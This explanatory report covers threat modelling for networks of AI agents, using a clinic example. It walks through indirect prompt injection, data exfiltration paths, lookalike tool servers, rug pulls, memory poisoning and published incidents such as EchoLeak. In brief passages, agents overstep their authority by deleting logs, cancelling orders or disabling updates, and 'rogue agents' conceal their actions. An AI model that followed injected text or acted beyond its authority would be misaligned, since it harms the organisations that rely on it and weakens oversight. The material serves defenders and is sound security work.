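# Threat modelling for AI agent ecosystems: entry points, persistence and unauthorised control

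## AI agents, agent ecosystems and threat models

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, using connected tools, data and often memory. For example, an agent can log in and change a customer's delivery date, whereas a chatbot would only explain how to do it. An agent ecosystem is a set of agents, tools, shared stores and services that exchange data or instructions, possibly across several organisations. Threat modelling is an older practice from computer security in which a team writes a threat model, a document that sets out what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, by which routes, and what the team will do about it.

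AI agents need threat modelling because they read text written by strangers and, in the same session, use credentials that let them act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

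### One task, step by step

An office manager at a small clinic might ask an agent to find out when the new vaccine fridge arrives and put the date in the shared calendar. The software around the model assembles a single run of text, called the context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the manager's request, in that order.

The model can only produce text, so to search a mailbox it outputs a request for the mail-search tool, with the supplier's name as the search term. Ordinary software logs in with a credential (a stored password or digital token that proves the right to enter) and runs the search. It finds an email from the fridge supplier and adds it to the context beneath the manager's request. From this longer text, the model outputs a second request, for the calendar tool, and the software makes the entry with another credential.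 Finally, the agent saves a note that the supplier delivers on Tuesday mornings, along with its contact address, to its memory, a file that the software will load into later sessions.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the same parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory, a planning process, and the privileges the agent runs with. In the clinic, the plan has only two steps, but on a longer job the agent may split the goal into subtasks and create further agents to do them.

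The supplier's email comes from outside the clinic, but it is in the same text as the manager's request when the model produces its next action. The calendar accepts the entry because the credential is valid, but the credential does not record whose words led to the entry.

### From one agent to an ecosystem

Suppose the clinic adds a second agent to handle orders, and the two agents share a database of notes on suppliers. The first agent now gets delivery dates from a tracking service that the courier company runs on its own servers. Text that someone at the courier company types can pass from the tracking service to the first agent, into the shared notes, and on to the ordering agent without anyone at the clinic reading it. The agencies warn more generally that if agent A fully trusts agent B, whoever compromises B can also affect A and anything else that relies on A.

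Two open standards carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to external tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and its latest version dates from July 2026. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different makers find one another, delegate tasks and return results.

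MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A connects one agent to another. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP connection as a host (the AI application), a client inside it, and a server that offers the tools and data. The courier's tracking service would be such a server. In A2A, a client agent hands a task to a remote agent, which has listed its abilities on an "agent card". Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation, which hosts the standard, says more than 150 organisations support it and reports live use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. A signature shows who published a card, but not whether the remote agent's next message is safe to act on.

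### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them somewhere the agent will read them, and the user becomes the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simple case in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

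Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix is available for language models, because all a model does is predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find one.

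Developers label the parts of a context as system instructions, user text or tool output, and train models to give each label its proper priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges these labels to be useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated why. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different labels and trained a probe, a small classifier, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. The probe then classified text that sounded like a user's request mostly as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 per cent where it was highest. Confusion and attack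 success could both have another cause, but in a separate experiment the researchers reworded attack text to keep its argument and remove the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the imitated style makes the attacks more successful.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove in three steps that a model cannot be guaranteed to make the same decision about refusing, calling a tool or writing to memory when outside text with the same meaning is encoded differently.

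1. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representations and must guess whether a given one came from a trusted or an untrusted source. With even odds beforehand, the best possible observer errs at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mathrm{TV})$. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, where the two sources look identical, to 1, where they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer is still wrong one time in twenty.
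2. Untrusted text feeds into the very computation that yields the decision, through attention, the mechanism by which each position in the text draws on the others.
3. Training covers a finite number of examples, and there are endlessly many ways to encode the same content, so no amount of training can certify that the decision stays put.

How much this proves depends on the overlap in step 1. Single words certainly overlap, since "send" and "you" appear in both instructions and emails, but Pant and colleagues only assume that the model's deeper representations do. The theorem also gives no failure rate, so it allows for a model that rarely errs, although an attacker who can send ten thousand emails may not be deterred by that. It applies only to safeguards inside the model. It does not cover a check in separate software, such as one that refuses to delete calendar entries whatever the model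 outputs, or a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate channels.

People want agents to act on what they read, which rules out the simpler approach of telling them never to act on anything they find in data. If a manager says "deal with the supplier's email", the agent should handle the supplier's request to confirm a delivery address. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested detectors on this difficulty, using pairs of professional emails that were identical except for one clause, which determined whether the message fitted the situation. None of the emails contained the stock phrases that detectors learn to catch. Prompt Guard 2, a widely known detector, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These emails are a harder test than ordinary crude attacks, so the score is not a detection rate for those attacks.

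Every channel an agent can read is therefore a security matter for the defender, including channels that nobody used to consider dangerous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists emails, calendar events, web pages, desktop notifications, images, video and audio as carriers. At the clinic, the list would also include the courier's tracking replies, the shared supplier notes and the agent's own memory.

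### The terms of a threat model

The UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model* (2026) is an example of a finished threat model, written for a fictional department. It consists of a description of the scenario, a diagram of the application marked with 14 things that could go wrong, a table that sorts them using STRIDE (a standard checklist of six kinds of threat), proposed countermeasures and a register of risks. A team needs a few terms to write a threat model, and the clinic can supply the examples.

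An asset is anything of value to the organisation. The clinic's assets include its money and patient records, as well as the accuracy of its calendar and the contents of the agent's memory, which are easier to forget. An adversary is someone who intends harm, such as a fraudster who poses as the fridge supplier. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assesses adversaries by their capability, intent and choice of target. It also lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat, so a threat model should allow for unintended harm.

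A principal is a person or organisation entitled to direct an agent, here the office manager and the clinic. The term dates back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which uses it more broadly for any entity in a computer system that holds authorisations and is accountable for them, potentially including an agent's own account. The narrower sense is more useful for agents because the fridge supplier may legitimately send the agent information but has no right to give it orders.

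A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. One is where the supplier's email enters the context, and another is between the two agents.

Least privilege is the rule that every user and program should have only the access its task requires. The fridge task needs permission to search mail and add calendar entries, but not to send mail or delete anything. David C passes on a stricter version for agents, from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading mail from the public would then have no more power than a member of the public. The stricter rule is attractive, but it forbids much of what people buy agents for.

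A component's blast radius is everything that can be harmed once it is compromised. If the agent can only read mail and add to the calendar, an attacker who compromises it can leak the inbox and create false appointments. If the agent also has the clinic's bank login, the blast radius includes the bank account.

NIST distinguishes between threat, vulnerability and risk. A threat is what could happen, such as a fraudster's email leading a clinic's AI agent to replace a supplier's bank details with the fraudster's. A vulnerability is the weakness that permits it, in this case an agent that reads outside email and can edit supplier records without anyone confirming the change. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If the clinic's manager must approve every change of bank details, the expected loss drops sharply, even though the fraudster can still send emails and the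 model still mixes instructions with data. Much of agent security consists of similar measures, since the mixing itself will not go away. Adversaries respond by waiting, switching targets or changing method, which NIST calls threat shifting, so a threat model goes out of date.

In conventional cybercrime, a botnet is a network of compromised machines that an operator controls without their owners' consent. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice described four botnets that together comprised more than three million devices, mostly home routers, web cameras and video recorders. The operators sold access to other criminals and used the devices to flood targets with traffic hundreds of thousands of times.

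A kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which a defender may be able to interrupt. The term comes from US military targeting doctrine. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied it to computer intrusions and named seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The attacker has to complete every stage, so blocking one is enough to stop the attempt. In the paper's example, defenders stop an attack at delivery and only later discover that it carried a previously unknown exploit. Brodt and colleagues have drawn up a similar chain for prompts that behave like malware, which they call promptware, but warn that attackers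 may skip or merge stages, which would leave defenders fewer chances to stop them.

### Three questions

A team that has mapped an ecosystem in these terms can ask of each part how a compromise could begin, how it could last and who would control the agent afterwards. At the clinic, a compromise could begin with any outside text, code or credential that can affect the agent, and the supplier's email is only the most visible candidate. A false instruction in one email disappears when the session closes, unless the agent has copied it into memory or the shared notes, in which case it will be back in the context next week. A fraudster may then control the agent by continuing to send it orders. Unauthorised control can also occur without an outsider. If the manager asks only for a delivery date, an agent that cancels the fridge order and buys a cheaper one has exceeded the authority its principals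 gave it.

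## How security teams build a threat model for a network of agents

Security teams model threats to agents by following the same steps as for other software. They draw the system, mark the trust boundaries, list assets and adversaries, find attack paths, choose responses and check the result. Every step takes longer with agents. Finding attack paths is also much harder, because a team that uses the usual method of checking each component in turn can approve a system that leaks data to anyone who emails it.

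### From the drawing to the final check

The drawing is usually a data flow diagram, in which shapes stand for people, programs and stores of data, and arrows stand for the data that passes between them. The clinic's diagram would show the office manager, the two agents, the mailbox, the calendar, the shared notes and the courier's tracking service. It helps to write beside each arrow who can put text into it and what the receiving agent can do. The arrow from the mailbox to the first agent would be labelled "anyone who knows our address; can edit the calendar", which shows that an outsider might be able to change the calendar by sending an email.

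The team then marks the trust boundaries on the diagram. In ordinary software, programmers decide in advance which component calls which, so the boundaries are fixed. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) explains that an agent's model chooses which tools to call, and therefore which boundaries to cross, while it runs, and that outside text can influence the choice. The diagram therefore needs an arrow for every tool the agent could call. If the clinic's agent has a tool for sending mail, the diagram needs an arrow to the outbox even if nobody has ever asked the agent to send a message.

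These diagrams grow quickly. Leath and Huang ran TITO, a program that drafts threat models from source code, on a sample assistant with five tools, and it mapped 24 assets and 169 data flows. A team can't study 169 data flows with equal care, so it uses its lists of assets and adversaries to decide where to look first.

Adversaries are easiest to sort by what they can already write to. A stranger can write to the clinic's mailbox, a courier employee to the tracking replies, and a receptionist perhaps to the agent itself. In an insider example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a member of staff asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the person asking is not in the privileged IT group. The list should also include harm with no adversary behind it, such as an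 agent that disables security updates because someone told it to maximise uptime.

For each path that matters, the team can remove the feature that makes it possible, add a control, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. The clinic might take away the agent's outgoing mail, have the manager confirm any change to a supplier's details, and accept that a wrong delivery date will occasionally reach the calendar.

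To check the threat model, someone assumes that each control has failed and works out what happens next. The check needs repeating because agents change often. When a developer adds a tool, rewords the standing instructions or connects a new memory store, the threat model no longer describes the system. Leath and Huang consider this drift the main problem. Their tool compares the threat model before and after each code change and can block a change that introduces a serious threat.

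### STRIDE

The UK government's example threat model is based on STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose initials stand for six kinds of threat. Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when a fraudster writes in the fridge supplier's name. Tampering is altering data without permission, for example by putting a false entry in the shared notes. Repudiation is the ability to deny having done something. If the calendar records only that "the agent" added an appointment, nobody can prove who asked for it. Information disclosure is a leak. Denial of service makes a system unusable, for example by flooding the agent with thousands of emails. Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one should not have.

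Reviewers apply the list in two ways. Some consider which of the six could happen at each shape and arrow separately. Others examine each interaction as a unit, meaning a sender, a receiver and the data passing between them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) summarises an experiment that compared the productivity and precision of teams using the two methods, and the teams that worked by interaction did better. This suggests that even a slightly wider view helps, although an interaction is still only one step of an attack.

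### EchoLeak

In 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own mail and files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the flaw as a combination of four things: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a way for its output to cause a request to an outside server. In a controlled demonstration, the researchers got Copilot to retrieve data from beyond the malicious email and send it out in a request that an attacker could observe.

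*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes a flaw in a Microsoft service as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning that the user did not have to click on anything. The product was in real use, but Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation of customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. If two expert bodies can differ this much about a flaw that researchers have fully documented, the scores in a team's own risk register deserve only modest trust.

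Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a component-by-component STRIDE review of such an assistant in which every component passes. The mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters documents and places no direct trust in them, only authorised staff can reach the model's standing instructions, and the connectors allow only approved tools. The harm comes from the sequence of steps, each of which works as designed, with no forged login or altered program: a stranger's text enters, the assistant retrieves it, the plan changes, a tool gathers private data and the data leaves.

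Schneider made up this review to illustrate the point, and a sharp reviewer might have done better. One of the ticks is wrong, because nobody can guarantee that a language model won't trust text it has retrieved. STRIDE also has the right category for the outgoing request, information disclosure. But the component-by-component procedure doesn't require the reviewer to connect that request with the stranger's email. Schneider recommends applying STRIDE to the whole attack path, which does reveal the flaw.

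A similar flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email could lead the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it to an attacker's address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and the provider fixed it in early August, with no evidence of a campaign against real victims. The provider's servers therefore belong in the security team's diagram, since the data may never pass through controls on the customer's network.

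### Following a path from end to end

Schneider instead builds the analysis from scenarios. He divides an agent system into five zones: the surfaces where input arrives, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory, and communication between agents. The team lists every channel into each zone, picks one and writes a short scenario in which an attacker uses it. They then follow the attack through the zones, considering at each point what could go wrong, what would stop it and what would happen if that defence failed.

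In one such story, a stranger emails the clinic an instruction meant for the agent. The instruction leads the agent to search the inbox, where it finds patients' letters. The agent then looks up a parcel on the courier's tracking service and puts the contents of the letters in the query. This sends the text outside the clinic, through a service that staff think of as a source of delivery dates. The story can branch if the agent also saves the stranger's instruction to the shared notes, where the ordering agent would read it.

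The team turns the worst stories into attack trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below, joined by AND where the attacker needs all of them and by OR where any one is enough. The clinic's leak needs outside text in the context AND access to patients' letters AND a way to send the data out, which could be the tracking query OR an outgoing email. Removing access to the letters prevents this attack, but blocking email alone does not, because the attacker could still use the query.

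The tree also helps a team judge whether two controls are better than one. If two independent checks each miss a tenth of attacks, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. Two detectors that rely on language models are unlikely to be independent, since wording that gets past one may get past the other. A software rule that allows only a parcel number in tracking queries fails for different reasons, so it is a better control to pair with a detector.

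Finally, Schneider checks every kind of session the agent runs for what Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. These are the three AND branches of the clinic's tree. If a session has all three, Schneider advises changing the design to remove one. The clinic could read patients' letters in a session with no outside connection, and track parcels in another with no access to the letters.

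Scenario analysis gets harder as the network grows. If five agents can all message each other, there are 16 routes from one particular agent to another that visit no agent twice. With ten agents, there are 109,601. A team can trace a few dozen by hand, so its choice of scenarios depends on what its members think of. *ATAG* (2025) proposes attack graphs, which map the possible paths through a multi-agent application and can be partly automated. Removing connections between agents helps more directly. If ten agents can pass work only down a fixed line, there is one route from the first to the last.

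### Four aids for naming threats

Attack stories written from memory leave out threats, so teams check them against published lists. Four that now cover agents are the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, MITRE ATLAS, MAESTRO and the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners.

OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in December 2025. It lists ten risks and names an example for six of them.

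| Code | Risk | What goes wrong | Example named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials take the agent beyond its scope | |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent relies on | GitHub MCP exploit |
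| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads to running code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False content changes later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through linked systems | |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation wins approval for harm | |
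| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that hundreds of contributors shaped the list and that its risks are not theoretical. The examples vary, though, and one of them, EchoLeak, had no known victims. The risks also overlap, since one attack can hijack a goal, misuse a tool and abuse a privilege, and the list doesn't show the order in which these happen. The list is more useful for finding controls. In May 2026 OWASP matched each risk to requirements in AIUC-1, a standard that auditors use to certify agents. Schneider notes that two requirements, preventing unauthorised agent actions and restricting unsafe tool calls, are each a main defence against six of the ten risks. OWASP cautions that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

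ATLAS, from the US non-profit organisation MITRE, classifies what an adversary does. Its tactics are the adversary's goals, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and its techniques are ways to reach them. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 more specific sub-techniques (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). The October 2025 release had 15 tactics and 66 techniques (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The number of techniques grew by about half in nine months, partly through a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that Cunningham and Dotter (2026) describe in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

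MITRE added a Command and Control tactic to ATLAS in April 2024 and a Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025, so a March 2026 note that said ATLAS had neither was already out of date. Lateral Movement has three techniques, which are phishing, invoking an agent's tools, and logging in with alternative material such as a session cookie. None of them specifically covers one agent passing instructions to another, so a team that finds such a path has to record it as tool invocation or as prompt injection, which ATLAS places under a different tactic, Execution. Command and Control has four techniques, two of which MITRE added in 2026, including the use of a victim's own AI agent as the channel.

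ATLAS is the most explicit of the four about evidence. It labels each technique Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and Realized if an adversary has used it in a real incident. For example, an agent's tool can be poisoned through hidden behaviour in its code, which is Realized, malicious text in its description, which is Demonstrated, or manipulative replies, which are only Feasible. Memory poisoning has its own entry under Persistence. However, ATLAS defines every tactic by what an adversary is trying to do, so it has no obvious place for an agent that exceeds its authority with no adversary involved.

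MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat-modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It classifies threats by the layer in which they arise, using seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) describes it as an extension of STRIDE and two other established methods. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that the older frameworks cannot trace a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools.

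Layers alone cannot do that either, because they show where a threat is but not what happens next. Leath and Huang trace an attack path with MAESTRO by linking findings across layers. In their sample assistant, user input could influence the model, the model's output went straight to the tools, and the tools could run commands and read files, with no permission check between these steps. Four other findings looked minor until the scan linked them. The demonstration is persuasive, but it comes from developers of the tool and the framework. Leath and Huang also place tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another, so two teams might well assign the same threat to different layers. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) proposes adding missing threats to the MAESTRO layers. One is a checking agent that reads messages from several agents with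 different roles and mixes them up. Another comes from a defence, because a monitor that rewrites agents' messages to suppress secret coordination can distort them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which all belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published their guidance on 1 May 2026. They sort risks into five categories by what an organisation has got wrong or cannot control:

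- Privilege risks come from agents with more access than they need, as in a purchasing scenario where an attacker borrows an agent's authority.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks once at start-up and never again. In the agencies' scenario, an attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses those old permissions to reach billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread an instruction or find a harmful shortcut.
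- Structural risks arise from the connections between parts. For instance, agents keep handing an ambiguous task back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and other agents then accept the resulting errors as true.
- Accountability risks concern who is answerable for what an agent did.

These categories suit a manager deciding what to approve, and they cover harm without an attacker more naturally than ATLAS does. However, the scenarios are hypothetical and do not break an attack down into techniques that a defender could look for in logs. The agencies' advice also differs in emphasis from MAESTRO. They advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because agents are software and face many of the same threats as other software. Schneider does not fully agree with either approach, since he keeps the traditional review and adds path analysis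 to it.

The clinic's leak would have a different label under each aid. In OWASP's list it is Agent Goal Hijack, and in ATLAS it is indirect prompt injection followed by exfiltration through a tool. In MAESTRO it starts at the foundation model and continues in the agent framework. Under the agencies' scheme it is mainly a privilege risk, because an agent that tracks parcels had access to patients' letters. All of these are correct, and the last one points to the simplest fix, which is to remove the agent's access to the letters.

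| Aid | What it classifies | Evidence behind it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Ways an agent system fails | Expert review and some named incidents or demonstrations | The order of events in an attack |
| MITRE ATLAS | What adversaries do, by goal and means | Case studies, with a maturity label for each technique | Harm without an adversary; instructions passed between agents as a route of spread |
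| MAESTRO | Where in the technology a threat arises | Worked examples, some from its own developers | What happens next, and how likely it is |
| Five Eyes guidance | What an organisation got wrong or cannot control | Agencies' judgement, with hypothetical scenarios | Specific techniques and ways to detect them |

### Do the aids find more threats?

No published study appears to have given several teams the same agent network, assigned each a different threat-modelling aid and counted the real flaws they found. Nor does anyone seem to have measured whether two teams using the same aid would list similar threats. There is little evidence even for ordinary software. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* mentions an experiment in which participants found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (short descriptions of hostile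 use), but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to agents, counting a threat as covered if a framework gave at least moderate guidance on it. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, which produced the Top 10 among other documents, came first with 65.3 per cent. ATLAS covered 52.8 per cent. Most of this guidance was indirect, and OWASP gave direct and specific mitigations for only 14.5 per cent of the threats. The comparison dates from March 2026, before the Five Eyes guidance and several releases of ATLAS. It also measures how well documents match a list that researchers drew up, not what a team would notice in a real system.

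*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) came closer to testing agreement. For the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments that agents make, it compared a catalogue of threats derived from MAESTRO with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT five times, kept MAESTRO's terms out of its input, and had another language model judge which threats matched. They also looked for threats that appeared only in STRIDE-GPT's output. This design can show how far the two lists overlap but not which is better, because a threat missing from STRIDE-GPT's output might be an oversight or an unnecessary entry in the catalogue. The researchers had hoped to consider *ASTRIDE* (2025), a platform that extends STRIDE to agents, but found no public materials for reproducing its analysis.

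The lists are also broader than the experiments behind them. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at the 22 that had carried out attacks and released code, data or other materials. Those experiments mostly tested the prompts, memory and tools of a single agent. Few covered complex networks of agents or attacks that unfold over a long time. Baek and colleagues say this describes only the studies they selected. Even so, a team modelling the clinic's one calendar agent has many experiments to draw on, but far fewer once a second agent starts reading the first one's notes.

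## How attackers get in

Attackers can get in through six channels: content the agent reads, tools and packages it loads, messages from other agents, shared memory and document stores, credentials and servers, and the instructions of a user or insider. These channels differ most in what the attacker needs beforehand. For example, anyone can email a clinic, but an attacker has to steal its calendar login before using it.

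| Channel | What the attacker needs | Trust boundary crossed | Access that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | A way to put text where the agent will read it | From the outside world into the context | Whatever the agent can do in that session |
| Tools, skills and packages | A component that staff install or the agent selects | From an outside supplier into the agent's software | The data agents send to the component, and sometimes the computer it runs on |
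| Messages from other agents | Control of one agent, or a way to pose as one | Between two agents, possibly in different organisations | The receiving agent's tools |
| Shared memory and documents | A way to write to the store, directly or through an agent that saves what it reads | Between those who write to the store and those who read it | Influence over every agent that reads the entry |
| Credentials and servers | A leaked key, or a server that requires no login | From the network into the service itself | Everything the key or server permits |
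| A user or insider | An account, or a place in the conversation | Between the person's permissions and the agent's | Actions that the agent may take and the person may not |

### Content the agent reads

Anything an agent reads can carry indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes probes that flag text in tool results that resembles an injected instruction, and a classifier in its coding product that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. A check on incoming text can miss an attack. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues tried an injection detector on a request for a forbidden file. The detector rated the request as certainly safe, and the agent read the file in four out of five trials.

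The check on actions fails when the harmful action looks like part of the job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public attack contest built around such actions. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing message. To win, the attacker must get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is routine, so an action check is unlikely to block it. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to give no sign of the attack, so the user would not notice either.

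Developers often add warnings to an agent's standing instructions, with mixed results. Qiao and colleagues had a simple agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction. The instruction changed the agent's behaviour in 90 per cent of 50 runs without a warning, and in all 50 with a warning about what not to do. Adding a specific step for responding cut the rate to 4 per cent. Results would differ with newer models, but a developer can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning helps without testing it.

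### Tools, skills and packages

A tool can affect an agent before the agent calls it, because the tool's name and description go into the agent's context. Packages add code that runs on the organisation's own computers. Skills, which are bundles of instructions for a kind of task, add text that the agent is supposed to follow.

Attackers can exploit the way agents find tools by imitating familiar ones. Anbiaee and colleagues explain that MCP clients recognise servers by name and description, with no cryptographic proof of who runs them, so an attacker can register a server under a name close to a familiar one. Attackers can also publish altered installers, which people use because they are more convenient than the official route.

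An attacker may also get tasks sent to a malicious agent, without breaking into any system, by describing it in flattering terms. Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a Gemini model 106 flight-booking tasks and a list of agent cards to choose from. The models picked the agent with the more positive description about 98 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the two descriptions were closer in tone.

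The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a registry of trusted components, an allow list of approved tools and versions, and descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. These measures stop most lookalikes. They are weaker against what Anbiaee and colleagues call a rug pull, in which a tool behaves well until people depend on it and then changes. Approving one version protects the clinic from a changed package on its own computer, but the courier's tracking service runs on the courier's servers and can change while keeping the same name. Fixed versions also keep their flaws until someone approves an update.

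Asking an agent to inspect a package before installation does not remove the risk. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warned in a 2026 brief that prompt injections in third-party code can compromise the agents people use to check it.

### Messages from other agents

An attacker can forge a message between agents, alter one in transit or replay an old one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, authenticating both ends of each connection, and refusing any agent or key missing from a trusted registry, so that an impostor would have to steal a key.

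Identity checks do not help when a genuine sender has been misled by malicious content. If a fraudster's email persuades the clinic's first agent that the fridge supplier has a new bank account, the agent will pass this on to the ordering agent over a properly authenticated connection. The ordering agent therefore needs a rule, enforced outside the model, about what each sender may change. It might accept delivery dates from the first agent but never payment details, though a false delivery date would still get through. A later section covers attacks that spread between agents in this way.

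### Shared memory and document stores

An attacker rarely needs to log in to a shared store, because the organisation's own agents will write the attacker's text to it, as the clinic's first agent does with the shared supplier notes. Staff can also let an attacker's text in when they file a supplier's brochure in a folder that agents search.

The usual defence is to limit who can write to the store and record where each entry came from, so that an agent can treat outside text with more caution. The record is easy to lose, because an agent's summary of a stranger's email carries the agent's name. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), observe that a summary of a poisoned conversation includes the injection. To be useful, the source label has to stay with the text through every rewrite, and a summary of ten emails should be trusted only as much as the least trustworthy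 of them. Most of what an organisation's agents remember would then count as untrusted, which few organisations will like. The danger also outlasts the session, as the next section explains.

### Stolen credentials and exposed servers

An attacker with a valid key can get in without manipulating a model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change, keys shared between agents and carelessly stored keys. Actions taken with a stolen key look legitimate in the logs, and detection software tuned to normal behaviour may miss them until something obviously odd happens.

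Attackers can get similar access through exposed servers without stealing anything. If the clinic ran its own model on a server that accepted requests from anyone, strangers could use it at the clinic's expense. An exposed tool server is often worse, because an attacker can call the tool directly and bypass every safeguard in the model. Anbiaee and colleagues note that the early version of MCP had no authentication and that a later update added it.

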